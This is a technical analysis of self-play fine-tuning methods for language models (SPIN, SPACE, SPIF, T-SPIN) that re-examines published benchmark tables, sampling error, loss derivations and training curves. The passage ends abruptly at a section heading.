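S-SimPO's last average looks wrong. It makes round 4 the best round, although the text describes a decline. The cause is an MMLU-Pro score of 39.40, after four rounds between 29.97 and 30.22. If the true score is 29.40, the average becomes 48.36, just below the base model's. The paper's second table, for Zephyr, supports this reading. It lists S-SimPO's MMLU-Pro scores in the first two rounds as 40.49 and 41.41, but the printed averages match only if the scores were about 28.6 and 28.8. With the correction, S-SimPO declines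 in every round after round 1, so the misprint hides the clearest evidence for the paper's argument.

Most of the decline comes from GSM8K, a mathematics benchmark. It accounts for 0.71 of the 0.97 points that S-SimPO's corrected average lost between its peak and the last round, and for 0.56 of the 0.77 points that SPIN's lost. Over the same rounds, S-SimPO's TruthfulQA score rose from 48.98 to 50.02. This resembles what happened with SimPO on ordinary preference data, where Llama-3-Instruct's chat scores rose and its GSM8K score fell by 18 points in a single training run. The pairs in that run were fixed, so the two responses in each pair could not have become more similar over time.

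How much of this is noise? GSM8K has 1,319 test problems. For a model that solves 38% of them, the standard error is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.38 \times 0.62}{1319}} \approx 0.013$$

or 1.3 percentage points. The difference between two independent scores has a standard error of about 1.9 points. Two related models tend to solve the same problems, so the error in comparing them is probably somewhat smaller. S-SimPO's fall from 41.51 to 34.38 is nearly four times the larger figure, and SPIN's swings of 5 to 7 points between rounds are also too big to blame on the choice of problems. S-IPO's largest change from one round to the next, 2.05 points, is not.

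The averages are less noisy than single benchmarks, but several of the tests are small. *Triplets Better Than Pairs*, by some of the same researchers, lists 500 prompts for IFEval and 448 questions for GPQA. Sampling error on these two tests and GSM8K alone gives the ten-benchmark average a standard error of at least 0.3 points. Many of the differences in the table are no larger than that.

### The same test on Zephyr-7B

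In an appendix, Wang and colleagues repeat the experiment on the fine-tuned Zephyr model from the original SPIN paper. The model started with an average score of 44.88 and a GSM8K score of 25.85.

| Zephyr-7B | Measure | Round 0 | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| S-IPO | Average | 46.22 | 46.70 | 44.62 | 45.03 | 44.76 |
| | GSM8K | 27.77 | 32.26 | 16.72 | 17.65 | 15.83 |
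| S-SimPO | Average | 45.54 | 45.80 | 45.30 | 45.22 | 44.76 |
| | GSM8K | 34.33 | 31.08 | 25.80 | 26.31 | 23.05 |
| SPIN | Average | 46.69 | 47.53 | 48.25 | 47.78 | 47.26 |
| | GSM8K | 29.34 | 31.08 | 36.62 | 33.59 | 31.69 |

S-IPO's GSM8K score halved in round 2, a drop of more than nine standard errors, and never recovered. Its ARC and MMLU scores rose slightly in the same round, so the damage was narrow. GSM8K and IFEval require a model to write out its answer, whereas most of the other benchmarks only compare the likelihoods it assigns to given options. A change in how the model writes could therefore lower the GSM8K score before it affects the rest, perhaps without any loss of mathematical ability.

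Zephyr had already had supervised fine-tuning on UltraChat, so it started closer to the data than the Mistral base model did. If closeness to the data causes instability, Zephyr should be less stable than Mistral, and for S-IPO it was. The SPIN results suggest the opposite, since its best round was 3.4 points above the starting average on Zephyr and only 0.9 points above it on Mistral.

The settings could explain the results as much as the losses do. Wang and colleagues report the optimiser, the batch size and the number of epochs, but not the learning rate, the number of seeds, or the values of $\tau$, $\beta$ and $\gamma$, and they don't describe a search over these values. A large $\tau$, for example, could explain why S-IPO's scores hardly changed on Mistral. The best $\beta$ and $\gamma$ for SimPO varied considerably between set-ups, so without a proper search the tables can't show whether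 S-IPO and S-SimPO fail in general or only at one setting.

SPIN on Zephyr can be compared directly with the original experiment because the ten benchmarks include all six from the leaderboard. The second row below gives the average of the published scores on those six.

| SPIN on Zephyr-7B, six benchmarks | Start | Round 0 | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | 58.14 | 60.80 | 62.12 | 62.97 | 63.16 | |
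| Wang and colleagues | 57.39 | 59.24 | 60.46 | 61.18 | 60.58 | 60.21 |

The starting scores differ mainly because of MMLU (60.92 against 56.90), and since the model is the same, the evaluation must have differed. Otherwise, the two runs look alike for three rounds, with gains that shrink at a similar pace. They diverge in round 3, when the original experiment raised $\lambda$ fifty-fold, having cut the learning rate the round before. If Wang and colleagues kept the early settings throughout, that would be enough to explain why their scores fell and the original ones didn't, even without a vanishing gap. This is a guess, since they don't state what settings they used.

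### How much separate runs differ

*Triplets Better Than Pairs* reports another set of SPIN results on both models, with nominally the same set-up as the same group's other paper. Comparing the two sets gives a rough measure of how much GSM8K scores vary between repeated runs.

| Starting model | Source | Round 0 | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | Wang and colleagues | 38.29 | 32.85 | 40.26 | 34.87 | 34.70 |
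| Mistral-7B | *Triplets Better Than Pairs* | 39.59 | 39.67 | 39.52 | 37.34 | 37.15 |
| Zephyr-7B | Wang and colleagues | 29.34 | 31.08 | 36.62 | 33.59 | 31.69 |
| Zephyr-7B | *Triplets Better Than Pairs* | 30.06 | 32.47 | 36.62 | 33.32 | 35.54 |

The sharp dip in round 1 on Mistral doesn't appear in the second run, which scores 6.8 points higher in that round. Two runs of the same method can therefore differ by about as much as the declines that need explaining. Both Mistral runs end below their round 2 scores, by 5.6 points in one and 2.4 in the other, so there may be a real late decline on GSM8K, though a smaller one than in the first run.

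For Zephyr, the round-2 scores are identical to two decimal places on all eight benchmarks the papers share, while the scores for other rounds differ. Two separate runs are unlikely to match this closely, so the papers probably report the same model for this round. By round 4, however, the IFEval score had fallen from 14.46 to 11.75 in one paper and risen to 22.88 in the other.

The averages in *Triplets Better Than Pairs* use the mathematics test MATH and the reasoning test MUSR in place of ARC and TruthfulQA. On Zephyr, which started at 38.56, SPIN averaged 40.07, 39.84, 41.14, 40.92 and 40.62 in rounds 0 to 4. On Mistral, which started at 42.51, it averaged 42.60, 42.52, 42.30, 41.30 and 42.32. Mistral's average fell by one point in round 3, mostly because IFEval fell from 25.56 to 18.31, and regained that point in round 4.

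*Your Self-Play Algorithm is Secretly an Adversarial Imitator* has the most careful design of the group. It tests three models with five random seeds each, and runs SPIN with its inventors' code and recommended settings. The table shows average scores across the paper's four main benchmarks (ARC, MMLU, HellaSwag and Winogrande). The last column shows results for plain supervised fine-tuning on the same UltraChat data.

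| SPIN, mean of four benchmarks | Start | Round 0 | Round 1 | Round 2 | Supervised fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 63.24 | 64.00 | 64.43 | 64.78 | 64.88 |
| Mistral-7B | 63.16 | 64.19 | 64.36 | 64.47 | 64.30 |
| Qwen3-14B | 72.91 | 72.97 | 73.44 | 73.35 | 73.29 |

The only decline is a dip of 0.09 points for the largest model. The paper reports GSM8K scores only for the end of the third round, by which point SPIN had raised Mistral from 33.36 to 39.13 and Qwen3-4B from 84.91 to 86.31.

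These results are weaker evidence against the claim of instability than they seem. In both of Wang and colleagues' tests, SPIN also scored highest in the third round, then declined in the fourth and fifth, which this experiment doesn't reach. The paper does include a six-round test, but only of its own method. The four benchmarks are also multiple-choice, whereas the large losses elsewhere were on tests with written answers. The results across five seeds do cast doubt on an early dip like the one SPIN showed in round 1 on Mistral.

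Another problem for SPIN is that its average after three rounds was within 0.2 points of the average from supervised fine-tuning on the same data without self-play (last column). SPIN did score higher on GSM8K, by 0.6 points on Qwen3-4B and 2.2 on Mistral.

Other comparisons with supervised fine-tuning conflict. Chen and colleagues found that another epoch of it on UltraChat lowered Zephyr's average from 58.14 to 57.23 and its GSM8K score from 26.76 to 25.85. *Triplets Better Than Pairs* reports that supervised fine-tuning of the same model on the full 200,000 examples raised GSM8K from 25.85 to 42.25, higher than any round of SPIN on that model in any of these papers. The two results probably can't both be typical. SPIN is justified partly by the claim that supervised fine-tuning can gain nothing more from the data, which seems to depend on details of the training.

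### What the training curves fit

Scores alone can't show why a model got worse, but the vanishing-gap argument can be tested during training. If the model's responses have come to match those in the data, the gaps should stay near zero and the pairs should produce little gradient from the first step of a round.

The published curves for SPIN look different. In the round-0 curves from Wang and colleagues, the reward gap between the data-set responses and the model's own kept growing even as both rewards fell, because the reward of the model's own responses fell faster. *Triplets Better Than Pairs* reports that the data-set responses had higher log-likelihoods than the model's own in round 0 but lower ones in rounds 1 and 2. In nearly half the round-1 samples, the data-set response had a higher reward but a lower likelihood than the model's own.

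The size of the gradient is more telling still. In *Your Self-Play Algorithm is Secretly an Adversarial Imitator*, SPIN's gradient norm starts near $10^4$ and quickly collapses to about $10^{-4}$. Suppose the pairs' weight $\sigma(-g)$, which starts each round at 0.5, accounts for the entire fall by a factor of $10^8$. Then it must have dropped to $5 \times 10^{-9}$, which requires a gap of

$$g \approx -\log(5 \times 10^{-9}) \approx 19$$

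At $\lambda = 0.1$, the log-likelihoods of the two responses would have moved apart by about 190 units, which is just under one unit per token for responses of 200 tokens. Because the norm is for a whole batch, nearly every pair would have to be that far apart.

This pattern suggests that the pairs are too easy, rather than that the gap has vanished. The model learns to separate them early in the round, the loss falls almost to zero, and the remaining steps have little gradient to train on. If the paired responses were identical, there would be no gradient at the start, when the measured gradient was largest. If only their distributions matched, sampling noise would still produce a gradient, and it wouldn't drop by eight orders of magnitude. The conclusion that the pairs are too easy is inferred from curves that the researchers plotted for other purposes, and none of these papers tests it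 directly.

One prompt in *Triplets Better Than Pairs* asks for a thank-you card to an organisation that helped in a crisis. The data-set answer is a complete letter, while the starting model's answer is a list of ten questions about the organisation, so a classifier would need little training to tell them apart. Differences also remain after the early rounds. A prompt in Chen and colleagues' appendix asks how the economic growth of the English town of Horsham compares with that of its neighbours. The data-set answer consists only of a disclaimer about lacking current figures and suggestions of where to look. After round 2, SPIN's answer opens with the same disclaimer but then quotes growth forecasts of 2.3% and 2.8% from a consultancy's report.

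Easy pairs would also explain why extra epochs on the round-0 data achieved so little, and why a new round, which resets every gap to zero, allowed training to progress again. They might explain the late declines too, if each round lowers the likelihood of both good and bad responses and these reductions accumulate. But this last explanation is speculative, because the published curves for SPIN cover only rounds 0 to 2 and the scores fell in rounds 3 and 4.

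Spreadsheet formulas are much closer to the situation in the vanishing-gap argument, because they are short and often have one obvious form. *FormulaSPIN* (2026) trains a model to write them using a modified version of SPIN. The share of self-generated training formulas that exactly matched the reference rose from 71.4% to 76.1%, and performance levelled off after three or four rounds without collapsing.

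## Scoring each response separately in SPACE and SPIF

Wang and colleagues designed SPACE (Self-PlAy via Noise Contrastive Estimation) to avoid the vanishing gap. It trains on the same kind of pairs as SPIN, but its loss scores each response on its own instead of subtracting one score from the other. SPIN's training curves show little sign of a vanishing gap, but scoring the responses separately could still keep both from losing probability at the same time.

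### Learning a distribution by classification

Noise-contrastive estimation learns an unknown distribution by training a classifier to distinguish its samples from those of a known noise distribution. The best possible classifier depends on the ratio of each outcome's probability under the unknown distribution to its probability under the noise. Multiplying that ratio by the noise probability recovers the unknown distribution.

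Suppose a pool contains $\mu$ responses from the current model $\pi_t$ for every response from the data. By Bayes' rule, the probability that a response $y$ in the pool came from the data is

$$P(\text{data} \mid x, y) = \frac{p_{\text{data}}(y \mid x)}{p_{\text{data}}(y \mid x) + \mu\,\pi_t(y \mid x)} = \sigma\left(\log\frac{p_{\text{data}}(y \mid x)}{\pi_t(y \mid x)} - \log\mu\right)$$

In the two-response example, A makes up 80% of the data and 50% of the model's output. With $\mu = 1$, an A drawn from the pool has a 62% chance of having come from the data, and a B has a 29% chance.

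SPACE puts the model in training, $\pi_\theta$, in place of the unknown $p_{\text{data}}$. The classifier's score is then $\hat r(y) = \log\big(\pi_\theta(y \mid x)/\pi_t(y \mid x)\big)$, which is SPIN's implicit reward with $\lambda = 1$. Maximising the likelihood of the correct labels gives the loss:

$$L_{\text{SPACE}}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{y \sim p_{\text{data}}}\big[\log\sigma(\hat r(y) - \log\mu)\big] - \mu\,\mathbb{E}_{y' \sim \pi_t}\big[\log\sigma(\log\mu - \hat r(y'))\big]$$

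*Direct Discriminative Optimization* (2025) builds a classifier from the same likelihood ratio for image models. It presents the method as a generative adversarial network in which the generator also acts as the discriminator, the normally separate network that tries to spot generated images.

To find the minimum, take one response with probability $p$ under the data and $q$ under $\pi_t$. Its contribution to the loss is

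$$-p\log P - \mu q\log(1-P), \qquad P = \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_\theta(y \mid x) + \mu q}$$

This is lowest at $P = p/(p+\mu q)$, where $\pi_\theta(y \mid x) = p$. This condition can hold for all responses at once because the data probabilities sum to 1. One exact round therefore reaches the data distribution for any $\mu$, provided the starting model gives every response in the data nonzero probability.

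Wang and colleagues prove this as Theorem 2. Theorem 3, that a model which matches the data will continue to match it, follows immediately because the optimum doesn't depend on $\pi_t$. Neither theorem distinguishes SPACE from SPIN, because SPIN has the same exact optimum at $\lambda = 1$.

### Supervised fine-tuning with a weight

The gradient shows what SPACE does before it reaches that optimum:

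$$\nabla_\theta L_{\text{SPACE}} = -\,\mathbb{E}_x\sum_y w(y)\,\big(p_{\text{data}}(y \mid x) - \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\big)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y \mid x), \qquad w(y) = \frac{\mu\,\pi_t(y \mid x)}{\pi_\theta(y \mid x) + \mu\,\pi_t(y \mid x)}$$

This is the form in the appendix of *SPACE*. The main text has $\pi_t$ instead of $\pi_\theta$ inside the bracket, which is correct only at the start of a round. With the misprint, the gradient would generally not be zero at the data distribution, and Theorem 2 would not hold.

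Without $w$, this is the gradient of supervised fine-tuning. The extra $\pi_\theta$ term then vanishes, because $\sum_y \pi_\theta\nabla\log\pi_\theta$ is the gradient of $\sum_y \pi_\theta$, which always equals 1. So on average SPACE is supervised fine-tuning with a weight on each response. At $\mu = 1$, the weight is 1/2 for a response whose probability hasn't changed during the round, 1/3 if it has doubled and 2/3 if it has halved.

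*On distinguishability criteria for estimating generative models* (2014) shows that in the extreme case, where the noise model is replaced with a copy of the current model after every training step, the expected gradient is half the maximum-likelihood gradient. *Statistical applications of contrastive learning* (2022) derives the same connection and notes that noise-contrastive estimation also approaches maximum likelihood, for any suitable noise, as the number of noise samples per data sample grows.

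Researchers developed the method for models whose probabilities don't sum to 1, because maximum likelihood takes a lot of computation for those models. Language models don't have that problem, and SPACE and supervised fine-tuning both aim at the same distribution and learn from the same data. If SPACE beats supervised fine-tuning, the reason must therefore lie in how training proceeds.

The theory also suggests that self-play need not become uninformative as the model improves. *Optimizing the Noise in Self-Supervised Learning* (2023) concludes that noise resembling the data is probably optimal or close to it. For SPACE, if $\pi_t$ already matches the data, the large-sample variance of the estimate is only $1 + 1/\mu$ times that of maximum likelihood, which is a factor of 2 at $\mu = 1$, 1.33 at $\mu = 3$ and 1.14 at $\mu = 7$.

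### What SPACE adds to SPIN

*Noise Contrastive Estimation and Negative Sampling for Conditional Models* (Ma and Collins, 2018) analysed two versions of the method. In the ranking version, the model identifies which of several candidates came from the data. In the binary version, it considers one candidate at a time and classifies it as coming from the data or not. With two candidates and $\pi_t$ as the noise, the ranking loss is exactly SPIN's logistic loss at $\lambda = 1$, while SPACE uses the binary loss.

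The ranking loss doesn't change if every score for a prompt rises by the same amount. Ma and Collins consider this an advantage, because a model whose scores need a different normalising constant for each prompt can still learn the right distribution. In their counterexample for the binary version, the constants for two prompts are 4 and 6, and the estimated odds between two labels are 3 to 7 instead of the true 1 to 3, even with unlimited data. SPACE avoids this failure because a language model's probabilities sum to 1 for every prompt.

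Sensitivity to the level of the scores can even help. When Ma and Collins trained small language models on newspaper text, the binary version reached a perplexity of 104.8 and the ranking version 110.6 (lower is better). Adding a penalty that kept the normalising constant near 1 lowered the ranking version's perplexity to 105.4. When both versions had this penalty, the ranking version did better for the two larger models.

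The difference between SPIN and SPACE shows up clearly near the start of a round. Let $g = \hat r(y) - \hat r(y')$ be the gap and $m$ the average of the two rewards. For one pair, with $\lambda = \mu = 1$, the Taylor expansions are

$$\text{SPIN:}\quad \log 2 - \frac{g}{2} + \frac{g^2}{8} + \dots \qquad\qquad \text{SPACE:}\quad 2\log 2 - \frac{g}{2} + \frac{g^2}{16} + \frac{m^2}{4} + \dots$$

The linear terms are the same, so both losses give a pair the same gradient at the start. SPACE penalises the gap half as strongly and adds the term $m^2/4$, which penalises moving both likelihoods together.

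If the two responses in a pair are identical, SPIN's loss is constant, but SPACE's loss is lowest when the response's likelihood stays where it was at the start of the round. The gradient there is zero, so the pair doesn't teach the model anything new under SPACE either, and only discourages that likelihood from changing later in the round.

The anchor breaks the tie between models A and B from the earlier example, which had the same gap but gave the preferred response probabilities of 0.60 and 0.15. SPACE's loss starts at 1.39, and is 0.59 for model A and 1.15 for model B. The loss still doesn't set a finite target for a pair that appears only once, because it keeps falling as the data-set response becomes more likely and the model's response less likely, as in SPIN.

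Chen, He and colleagues (2024), in *Noise Contrastive Alignment of Language Models with Explicit Rewards*, had already compared relative and absolute scoring on ordinary preference data. They show that DPO is a special case of a ranking loss and propose a binary loss, NCA, as the alternative. For a pair, it is

$$-\log\sigma(\hat r_w) - \tfrac12\log\sigma(-\hat r_w) - \tfrac12\log\sigma(-\hat r_l)$$

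where $\hat r_w$ and $\hat r_l$ are the implicit rewards of the preferred and rejected responses. Unlike in SPACE, the preferred response also counts as noise, with half weight. Its best reward is therefore finite: $\log 2$, or twice the original probability at $\beta = 1$.

In their experiments, the preferred response became more likely with NCA and less likely with DPO. On eight reasoning, coding and mathematics tests, Mistral-7B's average score rose from 24.5 to 35.7 with NCA and to 25.5 with DPO. The larger Mixtral-8×7B's average rose from 56.3 to 57.9 with NCA but fell to 50.1 with DPO. On chat tests with two responses per prompt, the ranking loss did slightly better than NCA. Chen, He and colleagues suggest that the anchor matters most when the preferred response is a correct solution the model should stay close to, which chat data often lack.

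### SPACE's results

Wang and colleagues trained SPACE with $\mu = 1$ on the same 50,000 examples and ten benchmarks as their SPIN, S-IPO and S-SimPO baselines.

| Model | Measure | Start | Round 0 | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | Average | 48.42 | 50.18 | 51.48 | 51.83 | 52.03 | 52.43 |
| | GSM8K | 37.68 | 41.32 | 45.41 | 45.55 | 45.84 | 46.02 |
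| | IFEval | 23.63 | 26.96 | 31.51 | 33.01 | 33.19 | 35.90 |
| Zephyr-7B | Average | 44.88 | 47.42 | 48.06 | 48.46 | 48.69 | 49.00 |
| | GSM8K | 25.85 | 40.49 | 40.56 | 40.64 | 40.94 | 41.93 |
| | IFEval | 2.76 | 10.65 | 12.14 | 14.19 | 16.28 | 16.82 |

SPACE's average score did not fall in any round on either Mistral or Zephyr. IFEval, TruthfulQA and GSM8K account for about three-quarters of Mistral's gain. Most of the improvement came in the first two rounds. Later rounds added only 0.2 to 0.4 points each, which is about as large as the sampling error, but the overall gain of four points is far larger. SPACE's best average beat SPIN's best by 3.1 points on Mistral but only 0.75 on Zephyr.

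SPACE has no $\lambda$, which amounts to fixing it at 1. At that value, exact SPIN rounds don't overshoot either. If Wang and colleagues ran SPIN at the original 0.1, they changed the scale of the implicit reward tenfold as well as the form of the loss. Running SPIN at $\lambda = 1$ would show how much of SPACE's stability comes from the anchor.

The reward curves are consistent with the anchor. In round 0, SPACE raised the reward of data-set responses and lowered the reward of the model's own responses, whereas SPIN lowered both. In rounds 1 and 2, the reward of data-set responses stayed near zero while the reward of the model's own responses kept falling. Wang and colleagues suggest that the model had found a good distribution and was exploring near it. But the gap between the two rewards widened within each round. If the model had matched the data, the best classifier would have scored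 every response zero, so the trained classifier was either still finding real differences or overfitting to the training pairs.

Raising $\mu$ adds a lot of computing time because the model must generate and train on more responses. The times below are for eight H100 GPUs.

| $\mu$ | Average, round 0 | Round 1 | Round 2 | GSM8K, round 2 | Hours per round |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50.18 | 51.48 | 51.83 | 45.55 | 4.0 |
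| 3 | 51.25 | 51.80 | 51.83 | 41.39 | 11.3 |
| 7 | 51.06 | 51.67 | 51.75 | 41.49 | 18.4 |

The extra responses helped in round 0 but no longer did by round 2, when the GSM8K score was four points lower with the larger values of $\mu$. Increasing $\mu$ from 3 to 7 never raised the average, which is roughly what one would expect from the variance factor $1 + 1/\mu$. At $\mu = 1$, five rounds take about 20 hours, four-fifths of which is training.

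Wang and colleagues also compared two rounds of SPACE, on up to 50,000 examples, with supervised fine-tuning of Mistral on 100,000 and 200,000 examples. SPACE had the higher average score, and supervised fine-tuning levelled off. A third set, of 400,000, contained the same 200,000 examples twice. The advantage may not hold on every test. In *Triplets Better Than Pairs*, supervised fine-tuning of Zephyr on 200,000 examples scored 42.25 on GSM8K, slightly above SPACE's 41.93 after five rounds, though SPACE used a quarter of the data.

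### Self-play as imitation of an expert

*Your Self-Play Algorithm is Secretly an Adversarial Imitator*, by Li, Zhang and colleagues, approaches the problem from adversarial imitation learning, a method from robotics. The learner sees an expert's behaviour but no rewards. One player chooses a reward function that scores the expert above the learner, and the learner then changes its behaviour to earn more of that reward. For a language model, the game is

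$$\max_r\,\min_\pi\; \mathbb{E}_x\Big[F\big(\mathbb{E}_{y \sim p_{\text{data}}}[r(x,y)] - \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}[r(x,y)]\big) - \psi(r)\Big]$$

where $F$ is an increasing *link function* and $\psi$ is a regulariser that limits the reward. As in SPIN, a KL charge with coefficient $\beta$ on each update allows the reward to take the form $\beta\log(\pi/\pi_t)$, so the model can play both parts. Li and colleagues classify existing methods by their choice of $F$ and $\psi$. The last three rows are imitation methods from outside language modelling.

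| Method | Link function $F(t)$ | Limit on the reward | Distance from the expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear SPIN | $t$ | Fixed maximum size | Total variation |
| SPIN | $-\log(1+e^{-t})$ | Fixed maximum size, as large as one likes | KL |
| SPIF | $t$ | Squared reward, averaged over data and model | Mixed $\chi^2$ |
| GAIL | $t$ | Logarithmic penalty | Jensen-Shannon |
| IQ-Learn | $t$ | Squared reward | $\chi^2$ |
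| LS-IQ | $t$ | Squared reward, averaged over both | Mixed $\chi^2$ |

The entry for SPIN doesn't follow from the game as written. The game applies $F$ to the difference between two averages. Because $F$ is increasing, the reward that maximises this difference also maximises $F$ of the difference, so the logistic link would give the same best reward as the linear one. SPIN instead applies the logistic curve to each pair before averaging, so its best reward depends on the likelihood ratio. The KL label depends on the contraction lemma, which requires $\lambda \ge 1$.

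### SPIF's squared loss

SPIF (self-play imitation fine-tuning) uses the linear link and a penalty of $\tfrac{c}{2}\big(\mathbb{E}_{p_{\text{data}}}[r^2] + \mathbb{E}_{\pi_t}[r^2]\big)$. Completing the square turns the reward player's problem into a regression towards $1/c$ for data-set responses and $-1/c$ for the model's own. With the log-ratio as the reward, the loss is

$$L_{\text{SPIF}} = \tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}_{p_{\text{data}}}\Big[\big(\beta\hat r(y) - \tfrac1c\big)^2\Big] + \tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi_t}\Big[\big(\beta\hat r(y') + \tfrac1c\big)^2\Big] + \tfrac{\zeta}{2}\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{both}}\big[\hat r^2\big]$$

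Here $\hat r$ is again the plain log-ratio, and the last term discourages large changes within a round. Like SPACE, SPIF scores each response separately, so adding the same amount to both log-ratios changes the loss. SPIF's targets are finite, whereas SPACE's classification loss keeps decreasing as the separation widens.

Li and colleagues used $c = 2$ and $\beta = 0.001$. The reward targets of ±0.5 look modest, but without the last term they call for a change in log-likelihood of

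$$\hat r = \pm\frac{0.5}{0.001} = \pm 500$$

That is about two units per token for a response of 256 tokens, the length limit for generation. The log-likelihood of a data-set response usually can't rise by that much. If it starts at −200, it can rise by at most 200, which gives a reward of 0.2.

The last term changes this completely. With $\zeta = 0.001$ and equal numbers of both kinds of response, a data-set response that appears once has its minimum at

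$$\hat r = \frac{\beta/c}{\beta^2 + \zeta/2} = \frac{0.0005}{0.000501} \approx 1$$

The real target is then about one unit of log-likelihood for the whole response, which is a factor of 2.7 in its probability. Near the data distribution, an exact round would halve the remaining error, but without the last term it would multiply the error by about −249.

This calculation uses the loss as printed for the practical algorithm. In the appendix's derivation, the last term is also multiplied by $\beta^2/c$. If the listed $\zeta$ belongs in that formula, the term is negligible and the targets stay near ±500. An ablation weakly supports the practical algorithm's version. Removing a negligible term should have changed almost nothing, but removing this one lowered Qwen3-4B's average after three rounds from 66.67 to 66.04, mostly through a drop of 1.87 on HellaSwag. The small effect also suggests that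 training stops well before it reaches either target.

Another ablation tested $c$ at 0.5, 2 and 8, which sets the reward targets at ±2, ±0.5 and ±0.125 respectively. The model trained with $c = 2$ scored best. Li and colleagues argue that large rewards make training less stable and small rewards leave too little separation between the two sources.

SPIF's gradient norm stayed between roughly 10 and 100, while SPIN's started near 10,000 and collapsed. The starting norms differ because each response's gradient is initially multiplied by 0.05 in SPIN at $\lambda = 0.1$ and by 0.0005 in SPIF, a ratio of 100. The smaller starting size is not much of an advantage in itself, since the AdamW optimiser rescales gradients. The lack of a collapse is more informative, because SPIF's squared loss keeps pushing any response that is far from its target, whereas SPIN's logistic loss flattens once the pair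 is well separated.

### The duality-gap bound

Li and colleagues' main theorem concerns the average model $\bar\pi$ and average reward $\bar r$ over $K$ rounds. With $J(\pi, r)$ for the expert's average reward minus the model's, they bound the *duality gap*, the total amount that the two players could still gain by changing their choices:

$$\max_r J(\bar\pi, r) - \min_\pi J(\pi, \bar r) \;\le\; O\left(\frac{(D+B)\,R^2}{\sqrt K}\right)$$

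$R$ is the largest allowed reward, $D$ is the largest KL divergence from the data to any allowed model, and $B$ measures how far apart rewards can be. A small gap means that no allowed reward function separates the average model from the data well. The theorem assumes a linear link and a network that can represent both the data distribution and the best reward.

Li and colleagues argue that SPIF's bounded reward, with $R = 1/c$, gives a tighter guarantee than SPIN's unbounded one. Part of this advantage is only a change of units, since halving every reward also halves the gap without bringing the model closer to the data. The bound is also too loose to explain the experiments. The proof sets $\beta = \sqrt K/D$, so $\beta = 0.001$ over three rounds corresponds to $D \approx 1{,}700$. Ignoring constants, the part of the bound that depends on $D$ is then $R^2/\beta = 250$, but rewards between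 −0.5 and 0.5 cannot produce a gap above 2.

### SPIF against SPACE

Li and colleagues tested SPIF, SPACE and supervised fine-tuning on 50,000 UltraChat examples with five random seeds. The first three rows show average scores across ARC, MMLU, HellaSwag and Winogrande, and the self-play scores were measured after three rounds.

| Model and measure | Start | Supervised fine-tuning | SPACE | SPIF |
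|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, four benchmarks | 63.24 | 64.88 | 65.70 | 66.67 |
| Mistral-7B, four benchmarks | 63.16 | 64.30 | 64.81 | 65.53 |
| Qwen3-14B, four benchmarks | 72.91 | 73.29 | 73.62 | 74.02 |
| Qwen3-4B, GSM8K | 84.91 | 85.67 | 87.24 | 88.55 |
| Mistral-7B, GSM8K | 33.36 | 36.94 | 39.52 | 40.44 |

When another group tested SPACE, it again beat both supervised fine-tuning and SPIN, but by less. Its lead over SPIN on Mistral was 0.3 points, compared with 1.1 in Wang and colleagues' results on the same four benchmarks after the same number of rounds. The two groups started from different versions of Mistral, however.

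SPIF's lead over SPACE, 0.4 to 1.0 points on the four benchmarks, is harder to interpret. The paper describes the settings for SPIF and SPIN but not for SPACE, and it tests values of $c$ on the same four benchmarks it uses for the comparison. SPIF also made three passes over the data per round, while Wang and colleagues had used two for SPACE.

In a longer, six-round run of SPIF on Qwen3-4B, the average score improved for three rounds and then levelled off. Li and colleagues see this as the natural limit of imitation, because the reward player has no differences left to reward once the model's responses resemble the data. This is consistent with their calculation that the best reward shrinks to zero as the two distributions converge. However, the plateau doesn't prove that they have converged. It could equally come from small updates or from differences that these four multiple-choice tests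 don't measure.

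## Keeping earlier models in the comparison

SPACE and SPIF address the concern about vanishing gaps by scoring each response separately. T-SPIN (Triplet-based Self-Play Fine-Tuning), proposed in *Triplets Better Than Pairs*, keeps the gap and adds another. Each training example contains three responses to the same prompt: the data-set response $y$, a response $y'$ from the current model $\pi_t$, and a response $y_0$ from the initial model $\pi_0$. The initial model's responses stay the same in every round. Even if the current model's text became identical to the data, the loss would still compare it with these worse responses.

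### From two players to three responses

As in SPIN, a main player scores responses and an opponent writes them. The main player's score $c(x,y)$ expresses its confidence that a response came from the data. It should rank $y$ above $y'$ and $y'$ above $y_0$:

$$\min_c\; \mathbb{E}\big[\ell\big(c(x,y) - c(x,y')\big) + \beta\,\ell\big(c(x,y') - c(x,y_0)\big)\big]$$

Here $\ell$ is the logistic loss and $\beta$ weights the historical term, the comparison with the first model. T-SPIN replaces the KL charge on SPIN's opponent with an entropy bonus:

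$$\max_\pi\; \mathbb{E}_{y' \sim \pi}\big[c(x,y')\big] + \alpha H\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x)\big) \quad\Longrightarrow\quad \pi^*(y' \mid x) \propto e^{c(x,y')/\alpha}$$

As in the derivation of SimPO from an entropy bonus, the term that depends only on the prompt cancels. The main player can therefore use $c = \alpha\log\pi_\theta$, and the opponent's best reply is then $\pi_\theta$ itself. Substituting this score into the main player's objective gives

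$$L_{\text{T-SPIN}}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\left[\ell\left(\alpha\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_\theta(y' \mid x)}\right) + \beta\,\ell\left(\alpha\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y' \mid x)}{\pi_\theta(y_0 \mid x)}\right)\right]$$

The loss has no reference model. With $\beta = 0$ it is S-SimPO without length normalisation or a margin. The lack of length normalisation could matter because, at the default $\alpha = 1$, fifty extra tokens with an average log-probability of −1 lower a response's score by 50.

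The two terms push the current model's response in opposite directions. With $\beta = 0.1$ and all three responses equally likely, the downward push is 0.5 and the upward push 0.05. If $y'$ and $y_0$ stay level, the upward push becomes the stronger one once the data-set response leads by about 2.9 units of log-likelihood. (The paper's appendix misprints these weights as $\sigma$ of the gap, which would favour pairs that the model already separates well. The correct weight is $\sigma$ of minus the gap.)

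### Where exact rounds come to rest

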